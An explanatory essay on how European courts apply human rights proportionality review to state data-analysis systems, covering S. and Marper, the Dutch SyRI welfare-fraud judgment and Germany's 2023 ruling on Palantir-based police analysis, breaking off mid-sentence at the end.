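# Human rights proportionality review and high-stakes AI deployment

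## What does a court ask when it reviews a measure for proportionality?

Courts, especially in Europe, use proportionality review to decide whether a state may limit a human right. Most rights have limits. A government may tap a suspect's phone or deport a foreign national if it has a serious aim, the measure helps achieve that aim and goes no further than necessary, and the harm to the people affected is not excessive compared with the benefit. The government must give reasons for each of these points, and judges decide whether the reasons are good enough.

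Judges developed the test in disputes over matters such as immigration control, airport expansion and intercepted telephone calls. Since 2020 people have used it to challenge software that public authorities use to score, match, flag or analyse individuals, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, data analysis by German police, live facial recognition in Wales and the screening of air passengers in the EU. Courts have so far said little about the newer question of whether it could also constrain a government's use of the most capable general-purpose AI models.

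Most of the law comes from two texts. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) binds the member states of the Council of Europe. National courts apply it, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is its final interpreter. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter) is part of EU law, and its final interpreter is the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

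### Article 8, step by step

Article 8 ECHR protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and most challenges to state use of data rely on it. Its second paragraph allows a public authority to interfere with these rights only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a list of aims, which include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a court asks in order whether there is an interference (an act of a public authority that limits the right), whether it has a legal basis of sufficient quality, whether it pursues a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary.

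*S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about DNA, shows how a court applies the questions. In January 2001 English police arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known in the proceedings as S., on suspicion of attempted robbery, and took his fingerprints and DNA samples. A court acquitted him in June. Police arrested Michael Marper that March on suspicion of harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled before trial and prosecutors dropped the case. S. and Marper both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA samples, and the police refused. The old law would have required the police to comply, but Parliament had just changed it after a public outcry over two suspects, one in a rape and one in a murder, who escaped conviction because the DNA evidence against them should already have been destroyed. S. and Marper lost in three English courts, then won in the European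 Court of Human Rights.

The British government denied any interference, arguing that stored fingerprints and profiles affected nobody unless they matched a future crime scene. In the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, Lord Steyn had leaned the same way. The Strasbourg judges disagreed, holding that a public authority affects private life when it stores personal data, whether or not anyone ever uses the data. Most software that processes records about identifiable people will cross this low threshold, so the next question is whether the interference is justified.

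A court first asks whether the measure has an adequate basis in law, which requires more than the existence of a statute. The rules must be accessible and foreseeable, so that people can work out, with legal advice if need be, when the authorities may act. They must also limit officials' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary use. Lawyers call this requirement "quality of law". In S. and Marper, the statute plainly allowed retention, but the court found it "far less precise" about storage and use. The court listed what clear rules ought to cover, including how long the data are kept, who else may see them and how they are destroyed. It did not decide whether the statute met the requirement, because that question was so closely tied to whether retention was necessary.

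Proportionality concerns what the state does to people with a power, and is distinct from quality of law, which concerns the rules that govern the power. Lord Reed, a UK Supreme Court judge, linked the two in a 2014 case. He said that the law must contain safeguards that allow a court to examine proportionality properly, but that whether the interference was in fact proportionate is "a separate question". The Court of Appeal quoted him in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case on live facial recognition. It also treated legal basis as a yes-or-no matter, making no allowance for the fact that the police were only running a trial. Having found the legal basis inadequate, the court did not strictly need to consider proportionality, and did so only because counsel had argued it in full.

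A government that loses on quality of law can in principle write better rules and continue much the same practice, whereas one that loses on proportionality has to scale the practice back or apply it to fewer people. The two grounds partly overlap because courts consider safeguards under both. In S. and Marper, the court counted the lack of any independent review of retention in its proportionality assessment.

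The government has to name a legitimate aim and show that the measure really pursued it. The Strasbourg court usually treats this step briefly and seldom finds against the state. In S. and Marper, it accepted the detection and prevention of crime as a legitimate aim in a single paragraph. Romania did fail this step in 2009, when it could offer no good reason for letting journalists publish pictures of a man in pre-trial detention.

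The case therefore depended on whether the measure was necessary. The Strasbourg court uses "necessary" to mean more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The state must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate to its aim. The British government reported that by September 2005 the national database held about 181,000 profiles that the old law would have removed. Of these, 8,251 (under five per cent) had since matched traces from crime scenes, in connection with 13,079 offences that included 109 murders and 116 rapes.

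The judges called the figures impressive but criticised them because they did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping the DNA of people whom no court had convicted. The government had also described some eighteen individual cases, and in most of them the suspect's profile had matched a trace from an earlier crime. Police could have made those matches at the time of arrest, without keeping anything indefinitely. The government's best examples were four people, suspected but not convicted, whose retained profiles later matched traces from rape victims. All four matches came within two years, so even a three-year limit on retention would have allowed them.

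The court still accepted that the larger database had helped to fight crime, but it objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep material indefinitely from a person of any age arrested for almost any offence. S. had been a child. People entitled to the presumption of innocence were treated the same way as convicts. The argument that a bigger database is a better one was also hard to reconcile with the statute, which let volunteers have their samples destroyed on request even though those samples add just as much to the database. All seventeen judges found a violation of Article 8.

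### The same test in four questions

The Strasbourg court packs a great deal into the single phrase "necessary in a democratic society". National courts tend to unpack it. In the UK the standard version comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about a Treasury direction that cut an Iranian bank off from British financial markets over its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. As the Court of Appeal recited it in Bridges, a court asks:

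1. whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
2. whether the measure has a rational connection to that objective;
3. whether a less intrusive measure would have served "without unacceptably compromising the objective";
4. whether, in view of all this and of how severe the consequences are, the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

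On these questions, the DNA database easily passes on aim and connection. It is vulnerable on less intrusive means, because Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and then for three years, with a possible two-year extension. It fails on fair balance, which was the basis for the Strasbourg judges' conclusion.

Fair balance is also the least predictable of the four. The Court of Appeal said that it "calls for judgement" and is not mathematical, and S. and Marper is an example. The House of Lords found retention proportionate on much the same kind of evidence. Even Baroness Hale, who thought that retention did interfere with private life, agreed that the state had justified it.

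German courts also use four steps: legitimate purpose, suitability, necessity, and proportionality "in the strict sense", which is the German name for fair balance. Their necessity step differs slightly from the British one. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), a ruling on police software, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) asked whether a less intrusive means would be *equally* effective. A milder measure that catches slightly fewer offenders is not equally effective, so a state can usually pass this step. The British wording is stricter because it allows a court to prefer a milder measure that works somewhat less well, if the loss is acceptable. In *Automated data analysis*, the German court dealt with purpose, suitability and necessity in a few short paragraphs and spent most of its reasoning on the strict-sense step.

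Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights as *Article 52*, sets a similar test. The law must provide for any limitation on a right, and the limitation must be proportionate and necessary. It must also genuinely meet either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the need to protect other people's rights. These aims are more open-ended than the list in Article 8 ECHR. Article 52(3) gives Charter rights that correspond to ECHR rights the same meaning as in the Convention, so the two systems rarely differ much.

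The Charter also expressly requires any limitation to respect the "essence" of the right. The ECHR has no such clause, though the idea appears in Strasbourg case law. No benefit can justify a measure that destroys the core of a right, so a court does not need to weigh one against the other. In its first Schrems judgment, the EU Court of Justice struck down a European Commission decision that let companies send personal data to the United States. According to *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter*, it did so because the decision deprived the rights to private life and to effective judicial protection of their essence.

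### How much latitude the state gets

The Strasbourg court leaves national authorities a margin of appreciation, within which it will accept their assessment even if it might have struck a different balance. The margin narrows where an intimate or especially important part of someone's life is at stake, and widens where European states disagree about the issue, particularly on moral questions. For general rules, the court also looks at how carefully the national parliament and courts examined the need for them. A legislature may choose a general rule over case-by-case decisions, even if the rule results in some hard cases.

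In S. and Marper, the practice of other states narrowed the margin of appreciation. Most states with DNA databases destroyed the material on acquittal or soon after, and England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in Europe in keeping it indefinitely from suspects of any age. The government argued that comparison with less advanced countries proved little because Britain led the field. The court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". That reasoning could apply to any government that adopts a new analytical tool early.

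National judges also defer, sometimes heavily. In Bank Mellat, however, the majority struck down the Treasury's direction after what Lord Sumption called "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence" (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). In 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered the same four questions in Shvidler, a businessman's challenge to sanctions under Britain's Russia regulations, and ruled for the government. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), the judgment means that a court of first instance must assess proportionality itself, not merely check that the decision was rational. But *Sanctions after Shvidler*, in the Solicitors Journal, highlights a passage saying that ministers were due a wide margin at all four stages because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. Much of the AI that governments most want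 to shield from scrutiny will be used in those two fields.

### Who can sue, and what they can win

A person who complains to Strasbourg must normally be affected by the measure, must first have tried the national courts, and can sue only a state. In the UK, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, a public authority's breach of a Convention right is a ground for judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging official decisions. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff backed by the organisation Liberty, used this procedure against his local chief constable. In Germany, people can sometimes challenge a statute directly. Eleven people did so in the case that led to the Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling on police powers in Hesse and Hamburg, even though the Hamburg police had never used theirs.

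*Exploring the limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* examines Article 51(1), which applies the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states "only when they are implementing Union law". Private companies are not usually the defendants under either text, although states can have a positive obligation to protect people from them.

Claimants also have to choose what to challenge. *Discretion, automation, and proportionality* (Enqvist and Naarttijärvi, 2023) distinguishes four points at which proportionality can come up in automated administration: the legislation, the system, the individual decision, and review after the event. A sound statute can authorise a badly designed system, and a decent system can produce an indefensible decision about one person.

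The remedy depends on the court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can declare a violation and award money, but it cannot repeal a law. The state must correct the violation, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives. S. and Marper each asked for £5,000 for distress. The court awarded them nothing for that, only €42,000 towards their joint legal costs, less the legal aid they had already received. Their main gain was that the UK had to change its rules for everyone in their position.

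British courts can quash an official decision, but the higher courts can only declare a conflict and leave Parliament to act when they cannot read an Act of Parliament compatibly with the ECHR. National judges must disapply national law that conflicts with directly effective EU law, which means deciding the case as if the conflicting provision did not exist. The EU Court of Justice can declare an EU measure invalid, as it did in Schrems.

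The German court can also keep an unconstitutional provision in force temporarily, as it did in 2023. It declared the Hamburg provision void. It declared the Hesse provision, which police were already relying on thousands of times a year, incompatible with the constitution but kept it in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions that the judges wrote. This avoids a sudden gap in police powers, but it leaves an unconstitutional rule in force for a few more months in a reduced form.

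Proportionality review differs in method from product regulation. The EU AI Act, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, protects fundamental rights in specific high-risk applications through the EU's existing certification system for product safety, so the conditions are fixed in advance for a whole class of systems. A court reviewing for proportionality starts from particular people and a particular use of power, and expects the authority to justify that use even if the product is certified.

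## Why did a Dutch court rule against the SyRI welfare-fraud system?

On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, violated Article 8 ECHR. It was one of the first courts in the world to stop a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

SyRI had not flagged any of the claimants. Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent, and the successful claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy organisations and an association of psychotherapists. The FNV, a large trade union, joined on their side. The writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari also sued, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. People with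 such a link would also have had trouble suing, since the authorities did not have to tell them they were in the system. The court therefore reviewed the legislation and the system it set up, not a decision about a particular person.

The court tested the SyRI legislation against the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) because the Dutch constitution forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against the constitution itself but lets them apply human rights treaties (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*).

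### How SyRI worked

SyRI is short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". Dutch agencies were linking their files long before legislation gave SyRI an explicit legal basis from 2014. A project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament passed the SyRI legislation without debate. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, both objected that the plans hardly limited the data the system could use, and the government largely ignored them. Members of parliament worried mostly about whether the scheme would cost more than it brought in through fines, according to *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (Çapkurt and Schuurmans, 2021).

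A SyRI project started when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run the system for a particular purpose. The project could use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education, fines and whether someone had to take a civic integration course.

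In the first phase, a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the coded data against a risk model made up of risk indicators, links between them and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, with more points for those less likely to occur. Cases that scored below the cut-off went no further, but for those above it, which were potential hits, the foundation restored the identity of the person or address and passed on all the related data.

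In the second phase, analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the potential hits, removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a risk report to the agencies in the project and, on request, to the police or prosecutors. A report could stay in a register for up to two years. The report was not a penalty, and an agency could not base an enforcement decision on it alone. People named in the register could ask to see it, but no law required anyone to tell them they were listed.

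By the time of the judgment, the government had run only five SyRI projects under the new legislation, including in Rotterdam and Haarlem. In Rotterdam, the system flagged 1,263 addresses as suspicious, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*.

### What the court accepted

The state did not deny that SyRI interfered with private life. The court left open whether the SyRI legislation met the quality-of-law requirement, as the European Court of Human Rights had done in S. and Marper.

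The parties agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but disagreed about whether there was a pressing social need for SyRI. The state cited €153 million in social security fraud, between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and €135 million in wider social damage, and the claimants did not contest these figures. In the Dutch text of the judgment, reprinted in *Annotatie NJ 2020 386* (2020), the welfare figure is a yearly one. Given these sums and the margin of appreciation, the court held that the legislature could reasonably see a pressing need.

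The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced nothing, and that stricter checks when people apply for benefits would make later detection unnecessary. The court held that they had not shown that stricter checks would remove the need for later detection. It also held that Strasbourg case law does not require a state to establish beforehand that an instrument works, so it was enough that SyRI was not an unsuitable means.

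This is a generous standard. The figures measure how much fraud there was in the Netherlands, not how much of it SyRI could find. It makes sense not to demand proof that a system works before a government has tried it, but SyRI was no longer new. The legislation required agencies to report the results of each project within 20 months of its start, so by 2020 the minister should have had results from the earlier ones. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, mention Dutch press reports that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The court did not return to SyRI's effectiveness when it assessed fair balance, where a poor record would have weighed against the state.

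In *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, published by OpenGlobalRights, Christiaan van Veen called the ruling on social need "somewhat disappointing", though he thought it was in line with the latitude that the ECHR allows. Van Veen directed a project on digital welfare states at New York University and helped prepare a UN submission in the case.

### Why there was no fair balance

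The court began the last step with the "special responsibility" that S. and Marper places on states that claim a pioneer role in new technology. It applied this idea even though the Netherlands claimed no such role, and even though it accepted that keeping DNA indefinitely, as in S. and Marper, was a different kind of intrusion. It reasoned that people find it hard to judge how a system like SyRI affects their private lives, so the legislature has to build in adequate protection against abuse. On this reading, the responsibility falls on any state that uses such tools, whether or not it claims to be a pioneer.

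The court defined adequate protection using three principles of EU data protection law: transparency, purpose limitation (collecting data for specified purposes and using them only in compatible ways) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). SyRI fell short on all three, though the court said most about transparency.

The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning to sort citizens into risk profiles, while the state said that it compared existing facts with a simple decision tree. The court could not check the state's account because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation did not rule it out. The data used in each project and the way the inspectorate made its final selection were also secret. The state said that the inspectorate had validated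 the models and verified the indicators in practice, but gave the court no way to confirm this.

The state said it needed secrecy because citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. Çapkurt and Schuurmans report that ministers had already given this reason when members of parliament asked for the algorithms and when campaigners filed a freedom of information request. The worry had some basis, since someone who knew the points and the cut-off could try to stay just below it. But the government had itself published several indicators as examples, such as a couple who live together while registered at different addresses, or a bank balance that rises sharply within a year. The court did not decide whether the worry was justified. It called the secrecy a deliberate choice and considered its consequences.

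People could not defend themselves against a risk report because they could not find out what had produced it. People the system had cleared could not find out whether the authorities had handled their data properly. The court could not check how the decision tree worked either. The missing validation matters especially because of how SyRI awarded points. A rare circumstance does not show that the people in it are committing fraud. Establishing a link requires comparing the indicator with the outcomes of real investigations, and the court had no evidence that anyone had done this properly.

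The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants, supported by Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, argued that this was self-reinforcing because investigators who look harder in one neighbourhood find more there, which confirms its reputation. In *Hi, I’m Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, an online question-and-answer session, the claimants' lawyer recalled that the court asked how the state chose the neighbourhoods and, in his view, got no clear explanation.

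The court found a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance against people with a low income or a migration background, and the legislation gave it no way to judge whether the authorities had dealt with that risk. The human check in the second phase did not help, because nobody outside knew how the analysts made their choices. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, or that using it only in certain districts was always disproportionate.

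The court's objections on purpose limitation and data minimisation concerned how much data SyRI could use and who controlled that use. The law limited the data to 17 categories, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that fell outside them. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body assessed in advance whether the linked files as a whole were proportionate. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The court also rejected the state's explanation for not carrying out a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of risks to the people concerned, for each project. The state had assessed the legislation as a whole once, before the current EU rules applied, but this did not persuade the court.

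### What the court did not decide

The claimants also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They argued that a risk report was such a decision and that the analysts' check was too limited to count as human involvement. The state denied this and argued that the exceptions to the prohibition would apply in any case.

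The court found that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect but did have a similarly significant one, because the report could stay in the register for two years and be passed to the police. It counted this effect towards the severity of the interference with private life under Article 8. The court did not decide whether SyRI met the full definition of automated decision-making or whether an exception applied, because its Article 8 ruling did not depend on either question.

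A ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR might not have helped the claimants much more. As Appelman and colleagues note, the regulation allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as an example. The court would still have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

The court also did not rule on the other GDPR provisions in the claim, or on the ECHR rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It declared the SyRI provisions not binding on the claimant organisations and the people they represent. Agencies' general power to share data to combat fraud remained in force. The court refused to order the state to destroy the data it had collected or to disclose the risk models used in two projects. It said that a separate administrative procedure existed for disclosure requests, and that the unlawfulness of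 the legislation did not oblige the state to hand over the models.

### Was this a judgment on balance or on secrecy?

The court ruled that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for anyone to conclude that the interference was justified. The court did very little balancing itself, and it accepted most of the state's substantive arguments, including the need, the choice of a data-linking tool, the wide range of purposes and, in principle, the use of risk profiles. Its ruling is narrower than a finding that SyRI was disproportionate, because it never held that linking these files would intrude too far even with good safeguards. The ruling also meant that the missing information counted against the state, and the claimants did not have to prove that a model they had never seen was biased or inaccurate.

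Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the judgment in much this way. They consider the reasoning solid apart from two slips, and they agree with the finding on transparency. They also think that another fraud-detection system might survive a challenge if the state were more open about it. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), in *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, instead attribute the result to all three data protection principles. Secrecy weighed most, but a fully public SyRI could still have lost, because publishing the risk model would not have provided independent review or shortened the list of data.

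The court did not demand full publication of the model. It said that the legislation fell short without insight into the model "or at least without further legal safeguards" to compensate for that lack of insight, but it did not specify the safeguards. An independent body that could inspect the secret model before each project is an obvious candidate, since the court elsewhere criticised the absence of independent review.

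Appelman and colleagues are more critical of the ruling. They agree that SyRI failed the test, but regard transparency as largely a precondition for asking whether the state may treat people as possible fraudsters in this way at all. They worry that a debate about what to disclose could distract from that question. They also object that the court handled discrimination as a matter of missing information, as though better documentation could fix stigma. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, call it innovative to link discrimination with the right to private life.

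Appelman and colleagues also object that the court skipped the legality question, which they think lends some legitimacy to the secrecy by treating it as a defect that safeguards can repair. *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, by Rachovitsa and Johann, likewise argues that digital welfare systems are likely to fail basic requirements of legality and protection against arbitrariness. The criticism has force, because courts usually treat the problems the Hague court identified (missing rules, missing oversight and unchecked discretion) as failures of quality of law. In S. and Marper, the Strasbourg court went on to condemn the power itself, whereas the Hague court faulted the safeguards. The state lost on proportionality, but it remained free to try again with better rules, much as it would have been after losing on quality of law.

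Reactions to the court's use of EU principles to interpret the ECHR were also mixed. Çapkurt and Schuurmans welcome it because it strengthens protection in practice. Appelman and colleagues think the court did not justify it properly, since the ECHR and EU law are separate legal orders. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the court wrongly assumed that the ECHR protects personal data at least as well as EU law does, when it protects them less, but they doubt this will cause problems in practice. The Strasbourg court has read several data protection principles into Article 8, so a court could probably reach a similar result from Strasbourg case law alone.

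No higher court has ruled on the case because the state did not appeal. It stopped using SyRI, which had apparently never found much fraud, and soon proposed broader data-sharing legislation. When Appelman and colleagues wrote about the case in 2021, the risk model, its indicators and its threshold values were still secret.

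## What limits did Germany's Constitutional Court set on police data analysis?

On 16 February 2023, three years after the SyRI ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link and search their stored data with analysis software. In the SyRI case, the state had kept so much secret that the judges in The Hague did little proportionality weighing. The German judges heard a detailed account of the software, and most of their judgment deals with how deeply such analysis can intrude and how much danger must exist before police may use it.

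The civil rights organisation GFF (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte) was behind both complaints. It brought the Hamburg complaint with a journalists' union and three other groups, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

### What hessenDATA did

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis platform from the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state parliament gave it a specific legal basis. The government argued that police kept their information in many separate systems, each with its own users and purposes, so they could miss signs of a coming crime. Its main example was the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders across Germany while police forces shared information poorly.

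hessenDATA copied data automatically from three police databases. It also used telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and the messages that police stations sent each other. Some of the traffic data came from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a particular mast. One such query produces around 100,000 pieces of data. Officers could add data from other states by hand or, with a court order, from social networks. The platform had no connection to the internet and used nothing from the domestic intelligence services. At the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

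The most contentious data source was the case-management system, where police record almost everything they deal with, including traffic accidents. It therefore holds data on witnesses, accident victims and people who reported a crime. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being documented there made a person involved.

The Hesse law allowed police to run a data analysis only in "justified individual cases", for either of two purposes. They could do so to avert an existing danger to interests such as life or the security of the state, and ran about 2,000 of these analyses a year. They could also do so to prevent any of a long list of serious crimes before a danger had arisen, and ran about 12,000 of these a year. Hamburg's law was nearly identical, but the police there had no platform for running the analyses.

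The court reviewed only the power to prevent crimes in advance, and only the question of when police could use it. It found the other complaints, including those about transparency and oversight, insufficiently argued. The power to avert an existing danger stayed in place.

### Why the laws failed only at the last step

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which the court derives from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. In principle, this right entitles people to decide who may know and use information about them. The court held that an automated analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose personal data it uses.

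Both states' laws passed the first three steps of the proportionality test. Preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim. The court accepted Hesse's explanation that police face growing streams of data in many formats and cannot find the relevant facts by conventional searches, especially under time pressure. It found the laws suitable in a single sentence, without citing figures for crimes the software had helped to prevent. It also found them necessary, because no less intrusive method would produce the same intelligence as effectively.

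The remaining question was proportionality in the strict sense. The governments of Hesse and Hamburg argued that the interference was slight. Hesse said that the software only brought together data that police already held lawfully, and Hamburg compared it to an officer looking something up in a file. The full German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023) records these arguments in more detail than the abridged English translation.

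The court did not consider the existing rules on reusing police data sufficient for data analysis. Those rules let police reuse data for the task for which they collected it. Police may use it for a new purpose only if that purpose is weighty enough that the constitution would let them collect the data again by similarly intrusive means.

The court answered that these rules date from a time when people did the linking, so police could learn only as much as people could work through. The software is designed to remove that limit. It can combine scattered records with assumptions about a person's contacts and come close to a full profile, which nobody could have assembled by hand. The analysis is therefore a separate interference and needs its own justification. How much justification it needs depends on how severe the interference is.

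### The sliding scale

How intrusive an analysis is depends mostly on the type and amount of data. It becomes more intrusive as it takes in more data, particularly data about people whom police have no reason to suspect or data obtained through serious intrusions such as telephone tapping. A state parliament can make the analysis less intrusive by, for example, limiting it to data from the state's own police, excluding biometric data, or requiring officers to add each file by hand.

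How intrusive an analysis is also depends on its method. The least intrusive is a simple cross-check, in which an officer enters a name and the system returns matching records. A search is more intrusive if it starts without a suspect or known facts and looks for statistical oddities in the data. An analysis is especially intrusive if the software rates how dangerous a particular person is.

The court allows police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, because these systems can refine police profiles or create new ones in ways people may be unable to follow. It also considers the error rate, the likelihood of discrimination and how hard it is to retrace the links the software makes. It noted that even conventionally programmed software can be too complex to check. It added, without naming Palantir in that passage, that software from private companies or foreign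 states creates a risk of outsiders gaining access to the data unnoticed.

Each level of severity then calls for a different justification:

| Severity | What the law lets the software do | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Build profiles of people's movements, behaviour or relationships, or expose uninvolved people to further investigation | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or a comparably weighty interest |
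| Less serious | Analyse people's data within narrow statutory limits on data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold where the analysis protects a particularly weighty interest |
| No separate intrusion | Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly, or identify dangerous places without producing information about people | Compliance with the rules on reusing data (purpose limitation) |

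An "identifiable danger" means that specific facts point to a certain type of incident within a foreseeable time, and to particular people whom police can identify well enough to aim the measure at them. General experience is not enough. For example, after someone blows up a cash machine, police may know that such attacks tend to come in series, but that alone does not show an identifiable danger of another one. They would need facts about this case that suggest who may strike again, and roughly when.

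Some requirements apply at every level. Police must give written reasons for each analysis so that someone can check them later. They may never analyse personal data for crime prevention without any grounds.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws fell into the most serious category because they put few limits on the data police could analyze or the methods they could use. In the court's words, the laws allowed "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click". They should therefore have required an identifiable danger, but they required only a justified individual case.

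At the hearing, Hesse said its police followed a stricter practice, using the power only if they suspected that someone had already committed a listed crime and expected similar crimes to follow. The court thought this helped, but found that police always assumed more crimes would follow for some types of crime, and routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable. Neither the statute nor any public document set out the practice. The list of crimes was another problem because it included preparatory acts, which can be criminal before anyone is in danger.

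Clear drafting requirements thus played a large part in a judgment on proportionality. The court held that a limit reduces the severity of an interference only if it is clearly set out in the statute or in published rules made under it. Even genuine restraint by the police does not count in the proportionality assessment if it is unwritten. The court did not strike the laws down for vagueness, which would have been a quality-of-law ruling.

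### Judging the power, not the practice

Hamburg had intended its law to be modest. Its interior minister told the state parliament that the city planned no "predictive policing", and legislators replaced the word *Datenanalyse* (data analysis) with *Datenauswertung* (data interpretation) to show that they did not want self-learning software. The court saw no significant difference between the two words, and the text still allowed data mining, artificial intelligence and danger ratings for individuals.

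Hamburg also argued that technology for unlimited analysis did not exist. The court declined to investigate whether that was true. It held that the severity of an interference depends on what the law permits, even if police have no plans to use those powers and the technology does not yet exist. The Hague court had made a similar point in passing when it noted that the SyRI legislation did not rule out deep learning, but the German court made it a general rule.

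The main reason for the rule is that software changes faster than statutes. Under the Hesse law, the head of the police authority could order a substantial change to the platform after a hearing with the state's data protection commissioner, and parliament had no further say. People also rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so they seldom sue. The court observed that ordinary judges therefore get almost no chance to narrow a broad law case by case, as they might with other police powers.

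The drawback of this rule is that a court may find a law unconstitutional because of uses that nobody intends. Hamburg argued that legislators may keep police powers open to new technology, and that judges should interpret the text according to what parliament wanted. But a parliament can exclude self-learning software in one sentence, which the court will then take into account, and Hamburg did not write its intended exclusion into the law.

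### Does it matter how many uninvolved people the analysis covers?

German constitutional law counts the number of people affected as part of the severity of an interference, even if the effect on most of them is tiny. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) explained this in a case about the search for terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In North Rhine-Westphalia, universities, registration offices and the central register of foreigners had given police about 5.2 million records. Police filtered these for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and had links to certain countries, which left 11,004. The nationwide operation produced a database of about 32,000 people and identified no "sleeper" terrorists.

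A Moroccan student challenged the profiling and won. The majority held that an interference with rights is more serious if it affects many people who have done nothing to prompt it. Such measures can make people afraid to use their freedoms, which harms democratic society as well as the individuals. The general threat of terrorism was therefore not enough to justify the profiling, and police needed facts that pointed to a specific danger.

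Justice Haas dissented, arguing that an interference affects each person separately, so it is no worse for one person when police also check a million others. If anything, Haas argued, people are more anonymous in a larger pool. Haas also thought that nobody would behave differently because of a check that takes seconds, whereas the majority thought that surveillance on this scale could make people feel watched.

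Haas's argument is hard to answer if the right protects only individuals. The majority's view depends on the right also protecting a social good, people's general ability to act without wondering what the state knows about them. English judges have taken an approach closer to Haas's and refused to add up small effects on many people.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) refined its position in a case on automatic number-plate checks in Bavaria. It held that the interference was more severe because police could secretly check any driver, but considerably less severe because the system deleted the plates of uninvolved drivers at once, before anyone had seen them. The court used both considerations again in 2023. Data matching that takes seconds and has no consequences for most people is less serious than it first appears, but the Hesse and Hamburg laws also allowed police to keep using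 data about uninvolved people and possibly to investigate them because of a mistaken result.

### What Hesse could still do

Reuters, in *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023), described the ruling as a win for critics of Palantir. Police in Hesse could go on using Palantir's software all the same. They kept the power to avert existing dangers, and until the court's September deadline they could use the crime-prevention power on these conditions:

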